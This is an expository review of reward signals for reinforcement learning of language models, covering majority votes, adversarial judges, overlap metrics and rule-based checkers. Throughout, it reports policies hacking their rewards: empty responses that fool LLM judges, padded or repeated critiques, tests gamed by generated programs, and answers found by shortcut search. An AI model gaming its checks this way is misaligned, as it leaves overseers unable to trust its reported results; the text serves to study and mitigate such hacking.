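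Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards in two ways. Reversing 20 per cent of them at random did not change the direction of the expected update. They then reversed the same share by a rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. This lowered the cosine between the resulting update and the true one to 0.29. A cosine of 1 means the updates have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. When the rule reversed about 30 per cent of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way. Majority votes behaved like the random errors, with a cosine of about 1 on all five models tested.

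This also helps to explain the collapses, because a model that answers 0 to everything repeats one mistake on every question instead of making scattered arithmetic errors. Wilson and colleagues examined only about the first 20 steps of training, long before the collapse on DAPO, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than chance would predict. Training on votes raised the accuracy of a 64-vote majority on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5 per cent.

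*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's certainty about its own output as the only reward. Wilson and colleagues list this among the methods that often recover most of the gain from true answers. But rewarding confidence favours the same kind of response on every question, so its errors cancel less well. Even after a correction for length, the cosine was between 0.94 and 0.97 on Qwen models and below 0.8 on Llama models.

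The two studies have different results for votes from a frozen model, which are external targets by the causal definition. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, frozen votes made training more stable and worked about as well as fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the useful update. Both results may be right, since the first study followed long runs and the second looked at individual updates early in training. Training on a frozen target may be slower but safer over long runs.

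*Co-rewarding* offers another way to stabilise the votes, using rephrased versions of each question alongside the originals. On three Qwen models, the votes' accuracy stayed stable on both the original and the rephrased questions.

### Questions written from documents

A policy that writes its own questions has even more control, because it chooses what to ask as well as what counts as correct. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), one policy proposes problems and another solves them. When a solution is easy to check, the proposer also writes test cases. Otherwise, the target is the solver's majority answer.

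With test cases, the proposer earns a reward if the solver passes some of them but not all, a rule meant to encourage moderately difficult problems. The proposer could also earn this reward by including one faulty test that a correct program would fail. Reference answers can also get worse over time. R-Zero, a method that writes questions without any source material, improved at first but declined after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of its own answer labels dropped from 79 to 63 per cent. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and describes a method that tried to prevent such drift by basing questions on real documents.

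In SPICE, one model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As the Reasoner, it has to answer without seeing the passage, and earns 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. The Challenger's reward depends on how often the Reasoner succeeds:

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where v is the variance of the Reasoner's results over eight attempts. If half of them are correct, v is 0.25 and the Challenger earns 1. If all or none are correct, v is 0 and it earns only 0.04. The two roles therefore can't both earn high rewards by settling on one answer that is always right, as a policy can under a majority vote.

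The Challenger's questions became harder over time. From a passage about the solar system, it first generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later it generated one about how far away a star must be for an alien moon to produce perfect eclipses.

SPICE's targets fall between fixed external text and model-generated targets. The policy can't change the documents, but it selects the fact for each question and writes the reference answer. The Challenger's reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is in the passage, so an ambiguous question that the Reasoner gets right half the time would receive the same reward as a good one.

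The documents seemed to help. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.9 per cent on tests of mathematics and general reasoning when the Challenger could read the documents, and 40.7 per cent when it couldn't. Some of the gain may come from more varied questions rather than more accurate answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried a fixed Challenger, the much larger Qwen3-32B-Instruct, whose reference answers the policy could not influence. With it, the 4-billion-parameter Reasoner averaged 43.0 per cent, compared with 44.9 for the full version of SPICE, and an 8-billion-parameter one averaged 45.6, compared with 48.7. The self-written targets did better than those from the stronger model, probably because the Challenger kept adjusting the difficulty to what the Reasoner could nearly do. That benefit comes from letting the policy choose the questions, which it can do without also deciding the answers.

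## Judges trained together with the policy

A judge may need to keep learning, like the Challenger in SPICE, because a frozen one goes out of date. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that many learned judges become less reliable when questions change in subject or difficulty, or the reasoning takes a new form. Training the policy causes such changes, as its answers gradually stop resembling the ones the judge learned from.

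Updating the judge on the policy's latest answers solves that problem. But Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that, without external grounding, the judge and the policy can converge on the same shortcuts.

How well a judge trained together with the policy resists hacking depends heavily on what it learns from. Suppose the policy has started to answer *banana* when asked about Mary's job. A judge that learns from its own verdicts will accept *banana* more readily after accepting it once. An adversarial judge instead learns to tell the policy's answers from those in real documents. Because *banana* appears only among the policy's answers, the adversarial judge gives it a low score.

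Neither judge's verdict is external by the causal test, because each judge takes the policy's output as input and has weights shaped by the policy's earlier outputs. But training the adversarial judge on those earlier outputs works against the policy, because the more often the policy repeats a trick, the easier it is for the judge to recognise.

### Generative adversarial distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use an adversarial judge for distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), works like this:

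1. Collect one teacher response for each prompt. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher.
2. Train the student to imitate these responses for one pass through the data. Meanwhile, start training the judge, called a discriminator, to score the teacher's responses above the student's. The discriminator begins as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score.
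3. Let the student write eight new responses to each prompt, and use the discriminator's scores as rewards for GRPO.
4. Train the discriminator on the new responses too, then go back to step 3.

For a prompt x, a teacher response y_t and a student response y_s, the discriminator minimises

−log σ(D(x, y_t) − D(x, y_s))

where D is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's response scores far above the student's. The student tries to raise D(x, y_s), which makes the same loss larger.

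GPT-5-Chat's responses are external to the student even though a model wrote them, but the student may still learn their mistakes.

### Why the best policy matches the text

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what an ideal discriminator would compute. If the teacher gives a response y the probability τ(y | x) and the student gives it q(y | x), the ideal score is

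D*(x, y) = log [τ(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

Because c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Ma and colleagues prove the formula by comparing two responses at a time. The loss from each pair depends only on the difference between the two scores and is lowest when that difference equals the difference between the two log ratios. The formula satisfies this condition for every pair at once.

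In the example about Mary, the documents can play the teacher, with probabilities of 0.5 for *nurse*, 0.3 for *doctor* and 0.2 for *therapist*. Suppose the policy's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Leaving out c, the scores are

- *nurse*: ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47
- *doctor*: ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10
- *therapist*: ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69

*Nurse* is the most common word in the documents, but it gets the lowest score because the policy uses it too often. Once the policy's probabilities match the documents', all three words score 0 and the scores no longer change the policy.

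With an ideal, up-to-date discriminator, the policy's average reward is minus the KL divergence of its distribution from the teacher's. This reward is at most zero, and equals zero only if the two distributions are the same. A policy that nearly always answers *nurse* gets about −0.69, although it would earn the highest possible reward under a majority vote or an exact match.

Real discriminators fall well short of this ideal, partly because they are trained on only one teacher response per prompt. They learn whichever differences most easily separate the two sets of responses, so they may learn to detect length or tone long before accuracy.

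### A frozen and a moving discriminator

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. After the student's warm-up, they trained a discriminator on the student's responses for two passes through the data, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking it with very long responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no sign of hacking in a run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

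Both discriminators were trained on the same teacher's responses, so this is good evidence that updating the discriminator along with the student can help. But the frozen discriminator was at a particular disadvantage because it had been trained against only one version of the student, and it had probably never scored a response of 1,300 tokens.

After training with GAD, Qwen2.5-14B received an average score of 52.1 from GPT-4o on held-out prompts, compared with 50.6 after ordinary imitation and 51.7 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. However, the student's responses averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329, so a bias toward longer answers in GPT-4o's grading could explain why the student outscored its teacher. The gap in length also suggests that the discriminator missed, or failed to correct, a fairly obvious difference.

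A judge can also be trained against a changing opponent and then frozen. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a "hacker" policy to get high scores from a frozen reward model, while an "auditor" learns to tell the hacker's responses from answers that people preferred. They then freeze the auditor and train a new policy, reducing its reward whenever the auditor flags a response as a likely exploit.

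With Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the share of programs that gamed their tests from 56.9 to 18.4 per cent, and slightly more programs passed held-out tests. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses reduced gaming less, to 32.3 per cent. A frozen judge may therefore be good enough if it has already been trained against a model optimized to fool it, at least until a policy finds an exploit the hacker didn't.

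### Learning from experts' answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use an adversarial judge to teach reasoning. Their method, RARO, needs a collection of questions with expert answers but no program that can check new answers. The policy reasons and then answers. A critic sees the policy's answer next to the expert's, without being told which is which, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments the rewards were:

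| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

Cai and colleagues derive the method by trying to make the expert answers as likely as possible. Computing that likelihood directly is impractical because it requires adding up every chain of thought that could lead to an answer. They show that one can instead learn a reward by raising it for expert answers and lowering it for the policy's. When the two kinds of answer have the same distribution, these adjustments cancel out on average, so the optimum again depends on the external text. The derivation covers a critic that judges one answer at a time. They added the side-by-side comparison and the ties to make training more stable.

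On a version of the Countdown puzzle with GPT-5's solutions as the expert answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained together with a critic reached 54.4 per cent accuracy. Ordinary imitation of the same solutions reached 40.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked the arithmetic reached 57.7 per cent, so the critic had evidently learned to give much of the same feedback as the program.

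The gap was wider on DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems. RARO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 44.2 to 57.5 per cent, while a direct check against the known answers raised it to 66.2 per cent. Both methods used the same answers, so an adversarial judge is a poor substitute for a direct comparison where one is possible.

For poems, which don't allow a direct comparison, Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 human-written ones as the expert answers. GPT-5 judged the trained model's poem better than the human one 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent after ordinary imitation. The improvement is large, but it depends on how GPT-5 judges poetry.

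### Cycling and collapse

Even an ideal discriminator is right only for the policy it has just learned from. In the example about Mary, *doctor* had the highest score. If the discriminator then stopped learning, the policy would drift towards always answering *doctor*. An updated discriminator would penalise *doctor*, and the policy would move on to another word. If the policy changes too much between updates, it can keep cycling between words without settling on the true frequencies.

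The problem gets worse when the discriminator forgets how to detect earlier faults. Ma and colleagues describe a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. If the discriminator trains only on the newest responses, its training data then contains many refusals and few invented facts. It can become worse at detecting invented facts, so the student can go back to inventing them.

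The proposed remedy draws half of each discriminator batch from recent past comparisons, while the student still trains only on its new responses. Across two students and three outside judges, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over ordinary GAD. In one run, the discriminator did worse than chance at recognising the teacher only once, compared with six times under ordinary GAD. In the same run, ordinary GAD's discriminator still picked out the teacher's response 89 per cent of the time on average, so the student was far from matching its teacher.

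Training collapsed completely when Cai and colleagues removed a similar store of old answers. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing wildly, apparently because the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had stopped detecting. Eventually the critic declared a tie every time.

The rewards encourage a critic that can't tell the answers apart to declare a tie, which earns it 0.55, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing. If every comparison is a tie, every answer from the policy earns 0.6, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The same thing happened when the critic had to give its verdict without reasoning first. Either change lowered the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3 to about 35 or 36 per cent.

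The discriminator and the student also have to be evenly matched. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, skipping the discriminator's warm-up removed GAD's advantage over ordinary imitation, and a discriminator larger than the student gave slightly worse results than one of the same size. The rewards in the 7-billion-parameter poetry run kept oscillating even with a store of old answers, though the poems improved overall.

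### Moving judges without external text

A judge that doesn't learn from external text can still be useful for a while. In Rentschler and Roberts's *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model writes and revises the criteria for grading its own reasoning. Its reasoning improved steadily even when these grades were the only reward. Random grades produced no improvement, so the criteria must have contained information about good reasoning.

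A judge trained together with the policy can end up learning from its own mistakes. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to avoid this without outside data. It trains the judge on pairs of responses and labels the better one by the roles of the policies that produced them, not by the judge's scores, so the judge doesn't simply confirm its own biases. But the policy assumed to give the better response will sometimes give the worse one, and the method has no external source to correct the label.

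A judge trained together with the policy can fail for reasons other than its changing during training. *RLVP* (2026) tested a model that checked its own actions for broken rules, such as overwriting a file without reading it first. On tasks where every attempt failed, a simple program that checked the rules worked well as a reward. The model's own criticism did not, although it caught every violation the program caught. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, so the paper attributes the failure to the critic's false alarms, which occurred at a rate of about 6 per cent.

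### Refreshing a judge with verified results

Developers can also correct a judge that changes during training by using results from tasks that a program can check. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its K2 model, describes such a system. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares pairs of its own responses using written criteria, some meant to block reward hacking. K2 first learns to judge from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the judge using K2's attempts at tasks with checkable results.

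Training the judge on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, ties it to facts that the policy can't change. This helps with essays only if better judgement about mathematics and code carries over to writing. If the policy learns to write confident conclusions because the judge scores them highly, no failed test will show that a confident essay is wrong.

K2 also uses one model as both policy and judge, and training the same weights for two jobs may have side effects. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, with test results as the reward. In a second run, they also trained the same small set of weights to compare programs and repair faulty ones. After five rounds, the second model's KL divergence from the starting model was about 34 times the first's.

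Between the first and sixth rounds, that model's pass rate on the training problems rose from 59 to 70 per cent. Its score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, fell from 79.9 to 77.4 per cent, a decline that a developer would have missed by tracking only the training problems.

The reward came from running the tests throughout, so this wasn't a case of a policy fooling its judge. Most of the additional training was on repairs, and comparisons had only a twentieth of the weight. The fall on HumanEval was about four problems in a single run. In RARO, where the policy and critic also share weights, using two separate models gave slightly lower accuracy, though the difference could be chance. Sharing weights is a risk worth monitoring, but these results don't show that it makes a judge easier to exploit.

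### How much external data a moving judge needs

The adversarial experiments used a lot of external text. GAD used 200,000 teacher responses, and RARO used about 131,000 Countdown puzzles, 103,000 mathematics problems or 40,000 poems, depending on the task. Both papers tested changes to the judge and the training procedure, but not smaller collections of text, so the methods might work with far less text.

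An adversarial judge probably needs a minimum amount of external text, because that text is its only evidence of what a good answer looks like. With too few examples, the judge could memorise them and give everything else a low score, so the policy would get no signal about how to improve.

A judge that can already recognise good answers should need less external data, because the data only has to correct its mistakes. Rentschler and Roberts's evaluator, for example, needed true answers for only a small share of the school mathematics questions it was trained on. In school mathematics, a true answer is enough to determine whether a solution is right. A judge of essays would probably need more data, since one good essay is much less useful for judging a different essay.

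The external data can be reused. If the judge keeps comparing it with the policy's latest outputs, an old answer key can expose a new trick, and so can a fixed collection of poems until the judge has memorised them.

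## Exploiting the comparison with a fixed text

The policy cannot change a fixed text such as an old poem or a printed answer key, but it controls the output that the comparator checks against that text. If the comparator scores some kind of output too highly, training will make that output more common. Comparators have different weaknesses. Some count shared words and ignore meaning. Others are language models, which process both texts but sometimes make serious errors in judging them. Many check only the final answer and ignore how the policy reached it.

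### Counting shared words

Since the early 2000s, researchers have scored translations, summaries and captions by counting the words and phrases they share with a human-written reference. The BLEU metric mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. CIDEr, designed for image captions, gives more weight to phrases that are rare in other captions.

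A simple score of this kind combines precision P, the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the output:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Mary is a nurse and works nights at the hospital". Three possible outputs would score as follows, counting either single words or pairs of neighbouring words:

| Output | F1, single words | F1, word pairs |
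| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary does night shifts as a hospital nurse | 0.44 | 0 |
| Mary is a doctor and works nights at the hospital | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| nurse hospital Mary the at nights works and a is | 1.00 | 0 |

The second sentence is false but scores twice as high as the first, which is true. The scrambled words get a perfect score. Counting pairs of adjacent words prevents this, but it gives the accurate paraphrase a score of zero.

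A policy that can't see the reference can't copy it like this. But it can learn which words and phrases turn up in most references and use them more often, whether or not they make a good sentence.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) saw the effect in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, where they rewarded summaries of news articles with ROUGE. The score for single words rose from 38.3 under ordinary training to 41.2, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.8 out of 10 to 4.2. The summaries tended to end in short, broken-off sentences. Combining the reward with ordinary next-word training raised readability to 7.0 and lowered the ROUGE score by a little over one point. That drop matters little if the lost points came from broken sentences.

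Captioning went through a similar phase. In *Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2017) trained directly on CIDEr and raised the best score on a standard test from 104.9 to 114.7. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) found that human raters strongly preferred captions from a model trained on a mixture of CIDEr and SPICE to captions from the same model trained on the usual overlap metrics. SPICE checks which objects and relationships a caption mentions, but it is not very sensitive to grammar, so it needs to be combined with CIDEr. It also requires a program that can parse every caption.

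Overlap rewards have done better on current models. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU as the reward in GRPO to teach models to follow general instructions. BLEU nearly matched a learned reward model even on creative tasks, where a single reference is only one of many good answers. On these tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the learned reward model and 60.4 after imitating the references directly. Random rewards produced no meaningful gain on general instructions, so the overlap with the reference must have carried useful information.

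Part of the explanation is probably that a modern model already writes fluently before reinforcement learning begins. It can raise its overlap with the reference text by covering the right content, whereas the summarisers of 2017 were still learning to write sentences. BLEU would still score the false sentence about Mary higher than the true one, so it remains a poor choice where one wrong word matters.

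### Matching the points in a human critique

A comparator can also measure shared arguments instead of shared words. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise two answers and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice is risky because a guess is right half the time. Even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with about 26 per cent of its correct choices. The researchers therefore also rewarded critiques for making the same points as a person's critique of the same answers, and used another language model to compare the two.

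The human text made grading more accurate. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled, GPT-5-mini was right 49 per cent of the time when it judged a critique directly and 86 per cent when it compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique. The most accurate method, which was right 94 per cent of the time, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure recall, the share of the human's points that the policy had also made.

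Recall nevertheless failed as a reward. The policy learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward while its benchmark scores fell. If a person makes two points and the policy makes twenty, including those two, its recall is 1. A test on existing critiques can't reveal this weakness if none of them is padded with extra points.

The researchers switched to F1, which gives the list of twenty points only 0.18 because its precision is 0.1. In longer runs, the policy learned another exploit, which was to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long and the critique reward rose, but its choices got worse.

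Repeating a point could raise the reward if the comparator counts every repetition as a separate match. Suppose the policy makes one of the person's two points and three irrelevant ones. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall 0.5, so F1 is 0.33. If it repeats the good point nine more times, 10 of its 13 points match and F1 rises to 0.61. In this method, any F1 above 0.5 earned the full critique reward. BLEU has long guarded against this kind of repetition by crediting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in the reference.

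To remedy this, the researchers instructed the comparator to check for repeated arguments before measuring similarity. They also gave the critique reward only when the policy chose the right answer. The full method's seven listed benchmark scores average 63.4 per cent, although the paper gives the average as 64.8. When the critique reward was given regardless of the policy's choice, the average was 62.8, and without any critique reward it was 61.6.

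These gains are modest for a comparison that takes a fair amount of time and labor. Each training step of the 7-billion-parameter model took 196 seconds instead of 156, even though the comparisons ran while the policy was generating text. Some of that time went to a second model that predicted the reward for answers without a human critique. The method also requires people to write critiques and an outside model to compare them.

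### Judges that see the correct answer

RLPT uses a language model as its comparator because such a model can recognise a correct answer phrased in unfamiliar words. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that did the same job for a policy learning to answer questions. Unlike a reference-free judge, it was given the correct answer.

One training run collapsed, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94 per cent of the responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90 per cent of those.

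Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses on other judges. They included a blank space, a full stop, a colon, "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them contains an answer, so a judge should never accept one. Across five sets of questions, the judges accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst combination of response and question set (%) |
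| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, trained to compare answers | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

On ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have had no warning.

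Within the Qwen family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models best combined accuracy with few false acceptances. The smallest model had the fewest false acceptances, but its verdicts agreed poorly with GPT-4o's. The largest models wrongly accepted far more responses than the mid-sized ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and accepts the response because its own answer matches the reference, without really checking the response.

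Removing the question from the judge's prompt partly supported this idea. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on a broader set of reasoning questions. Removing the question does little harm in mathematics, where "408" means the same thing whatever the question was. It is less suitable for open-ended questions, because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

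Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was less reliable. This reduced the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 per cent but raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a more resistant judge. They started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", all labelled as wrong. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1 per cent of the time and still agreed closely with human graders.

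Much of the improvement came from the original examples. A judge that another team had trained on those alone already had an average rate of 1.1 per cent, though its worst rate was 11.5 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the new judge. The extra examples were easy to produce but covered only one kind of trick. Zhao and colleagues did not use the new judge to train a policy.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes later experiments by Li's group that did test a hardened judge during training. With an ordinary judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to write nothing. Li's group searched for short strings that the judge would wrongly accept and trained it to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses across two sets of problems and cut average false acceptances per run from 655 to 42. A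 new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. Developers would therefore have to repeat the search as training continues, much as an adversarial judge keeps learning from the policy's latest exploits.

Another approach leaves less to the language model's judgment. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a model to extract the value that a response gives and a fixed program to check it. In a test on responses that discussed the correct answer, sometimes repeatedly, but never chose it, the judge wrongly credited about 15 per cent without the program and fewer with it. Accuracy on normal responses was similar either way. An extracting model that was shown the correct value could also copy it instead of finding the one in the response. Splitting the work between a model and a program appears to lose little accuracy,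 but it works only where a response can be reduced to values that a program can compare.

Paying for a better judge helps too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used lists of written criteria instead of reference texts, but the judge's task was similar. The study compared training with GPT-4o-mini and with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of stronger models checked the criteria that each judge had newly credited during medical training. Gupta and Joshi report that the share credited by mistake grew from 39 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

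### Finding the answer in the output

Before a rule can compare a final answer with the key, a program called a parser has to find that answer in the output. Developers usually tell the policy to put the answer in a box, using a command from mathematical typesetting. If the policy could produce either 398 or 408 for 17 × 24, it might hedge by writing both numbers in separate boxes. This earns full marks only if the parser accepts a response when any box matches.

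Reading only the last box stops the trick, but a policy that boxes the right answer and then adds a boxed remark gets no reward. Rejecting every response with more than one box is stricter, and it also denies reward to correct solutions that box an intermediate result.

Extra text in a response can make a parser accept a wrong answer, even when only one answer is correct. For example, a program that searches the last line for "408" would accept "The answer is not 408". A parser that extracts a number might read "408 or 398" as 408 and ignore the rest. Requiring a number and nothing else would block both, but it would also reject "408 apples".

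Such mistakes are common in real checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form. They also found a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand would produce this error. Such a tolerance is harmless for a measured length but not for a question that asks for an exact count.

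Policies adapt to these details. In one study Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English. In another, a policy learned to add the box that the parser required. These changes don't mean that the policies got better at the task, but they also don't earn reward for wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi also review, trained a policy on arithmetic tasks using a checker they had deliberately made to accept wrong answers that contained certain words. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the policy ended up actually solving 0.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", real accuracy stuck at 64.3 per cent. An error that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because the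 policy never learned to exploit it.

The damage depended on the product of how often the policy used the word at the start and how much more reward it earned with the word than without it. A loophole does no harm if the policy never finds it, or if exploiting it earns no more reward than doing the task properly. A simple comparison of short strings is fairly safe partly because a policy is unlikely to write most of the responses that would fool it by chance.

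Checking some responses with a fully reliable judge helped only partly. Using the judge for one step in ten let the policy eventually recover in runs where accuracy would otherwise have got stuck. Preventing a complete collapse took a reliable judge at every second step, and even then the policy kept using the word. A developer who can get that many reliable verdicts has much less need for the faulty checker.

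Closing loopholes usually means rejecting more good answers. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", for which the reference answer is "No". A typical rule accepts "No" but rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognised 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 per cent in general science. In another audit, 38.5 per cent of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

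A common compromise is to have a language model recheck an answer only when the rule rejects it. In one study, using a small 1.5-billion-parameter model this way improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step 6 per cent slower. But the recheck can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so it brings back some of the risk that the strict rule had removed. The study did not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers.

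### Right answers without a derivation

A checker that reads only the final answer can also reward something the developer didn't want, even when it works perfectly. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem where the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied sets of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues call this "solution hacking" because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it with number theory.

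Their definition covers guessing, searching and extrapolating from a few cases when these replace a derivation that the problem calls for. Trying all the possibilities is still legitimate if the solver shows that none is missing, and so is checking a result that the solver has already derived.

The primes are a debatable example of exploitation. A number has only one prime factorisation, so if the model's primes multiply to the number, its answer is correct. The model solved the task if the goal was to find the primes, but if the developer wanted to teach it number theory, the reward went to a policy that used hardly any. It is worse when a model remembers a plausible formula, checks that it fits one condition in the problem and never considers other formulas that would fit too.

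Ren and colleagues asked eleven models to solve problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and used a panel of other models to look for shortcuts in the solutions. The panel found shortcuts in 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 per cent of those to competition problems and 37.4 per cent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, which has questions at the limit of expert knowledge. Among answers that a normal checker would mark correct, the share that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

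These rates are rough, so the increase with difficulty is more convincing than any single percentage. The panel agreed with human experts on about 75 per cent of solutions. It missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, but with these error rates the panel would overestimate the share of solutions using a shortcut wherever the true share was below about 30 per cent.

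The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether training on final answers caused them to use shortcuts. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini used fewer shortcuts than older ones. The share for Claude Opus fell from 50 to 20 per cent over three versions and then rose to 35 per cent in the next.

Gupta and Joshi describe more direct evidence from training. A group led by Helff trained policies to infer a general rule from labelled examples in logic problems, but the checker tested only whether the labels came out right. Some policies learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard problems. From about step 250, the reward kept rising without a matching improvement on the real task. The gap nearly disappeared when the checker also tested each rule on an equivalent version of the problem. Such a check works for only one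 kind of problem, and somebody has to design it.

Ren and colleagues tried to discourage shortcuts with instructions that also let a model say it couldn't solve a problem rigorously. The strictest version cut the share of solutions that used shortcuts from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent. Accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, mostly because the models declined to answer 22.5 per cent of the problems. The instructions also suppressed some good work, since the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent.

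Choosing different questions may take less effort. The shortcut rate was 16 per cent on one difficult physics benchmark, compared with 42 per cent on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas. However, when the answers are formulas, a checker has to recognise the same formula in many forms, and rule-based checkers often fail to do so.

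Guessing is easiest when there are only a few possible answers. When a guess is correct, GRPO also reinforces the bad reasoning that came before it. Over many questions, the luck mostly averages out. But if one option is correct more often than the others in the training data, a habit of choosing it will earn extra reward and become more common.

Wang, Pham and colleagues studied this in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), using multiple-choice logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The policy's accuracy rose sharply on the training questions but fell from 45.6 to 44.3 per cent on new ones. That drop is small enough to be chance, so the clearer sign of trouble is that the training gains didn't carry over.

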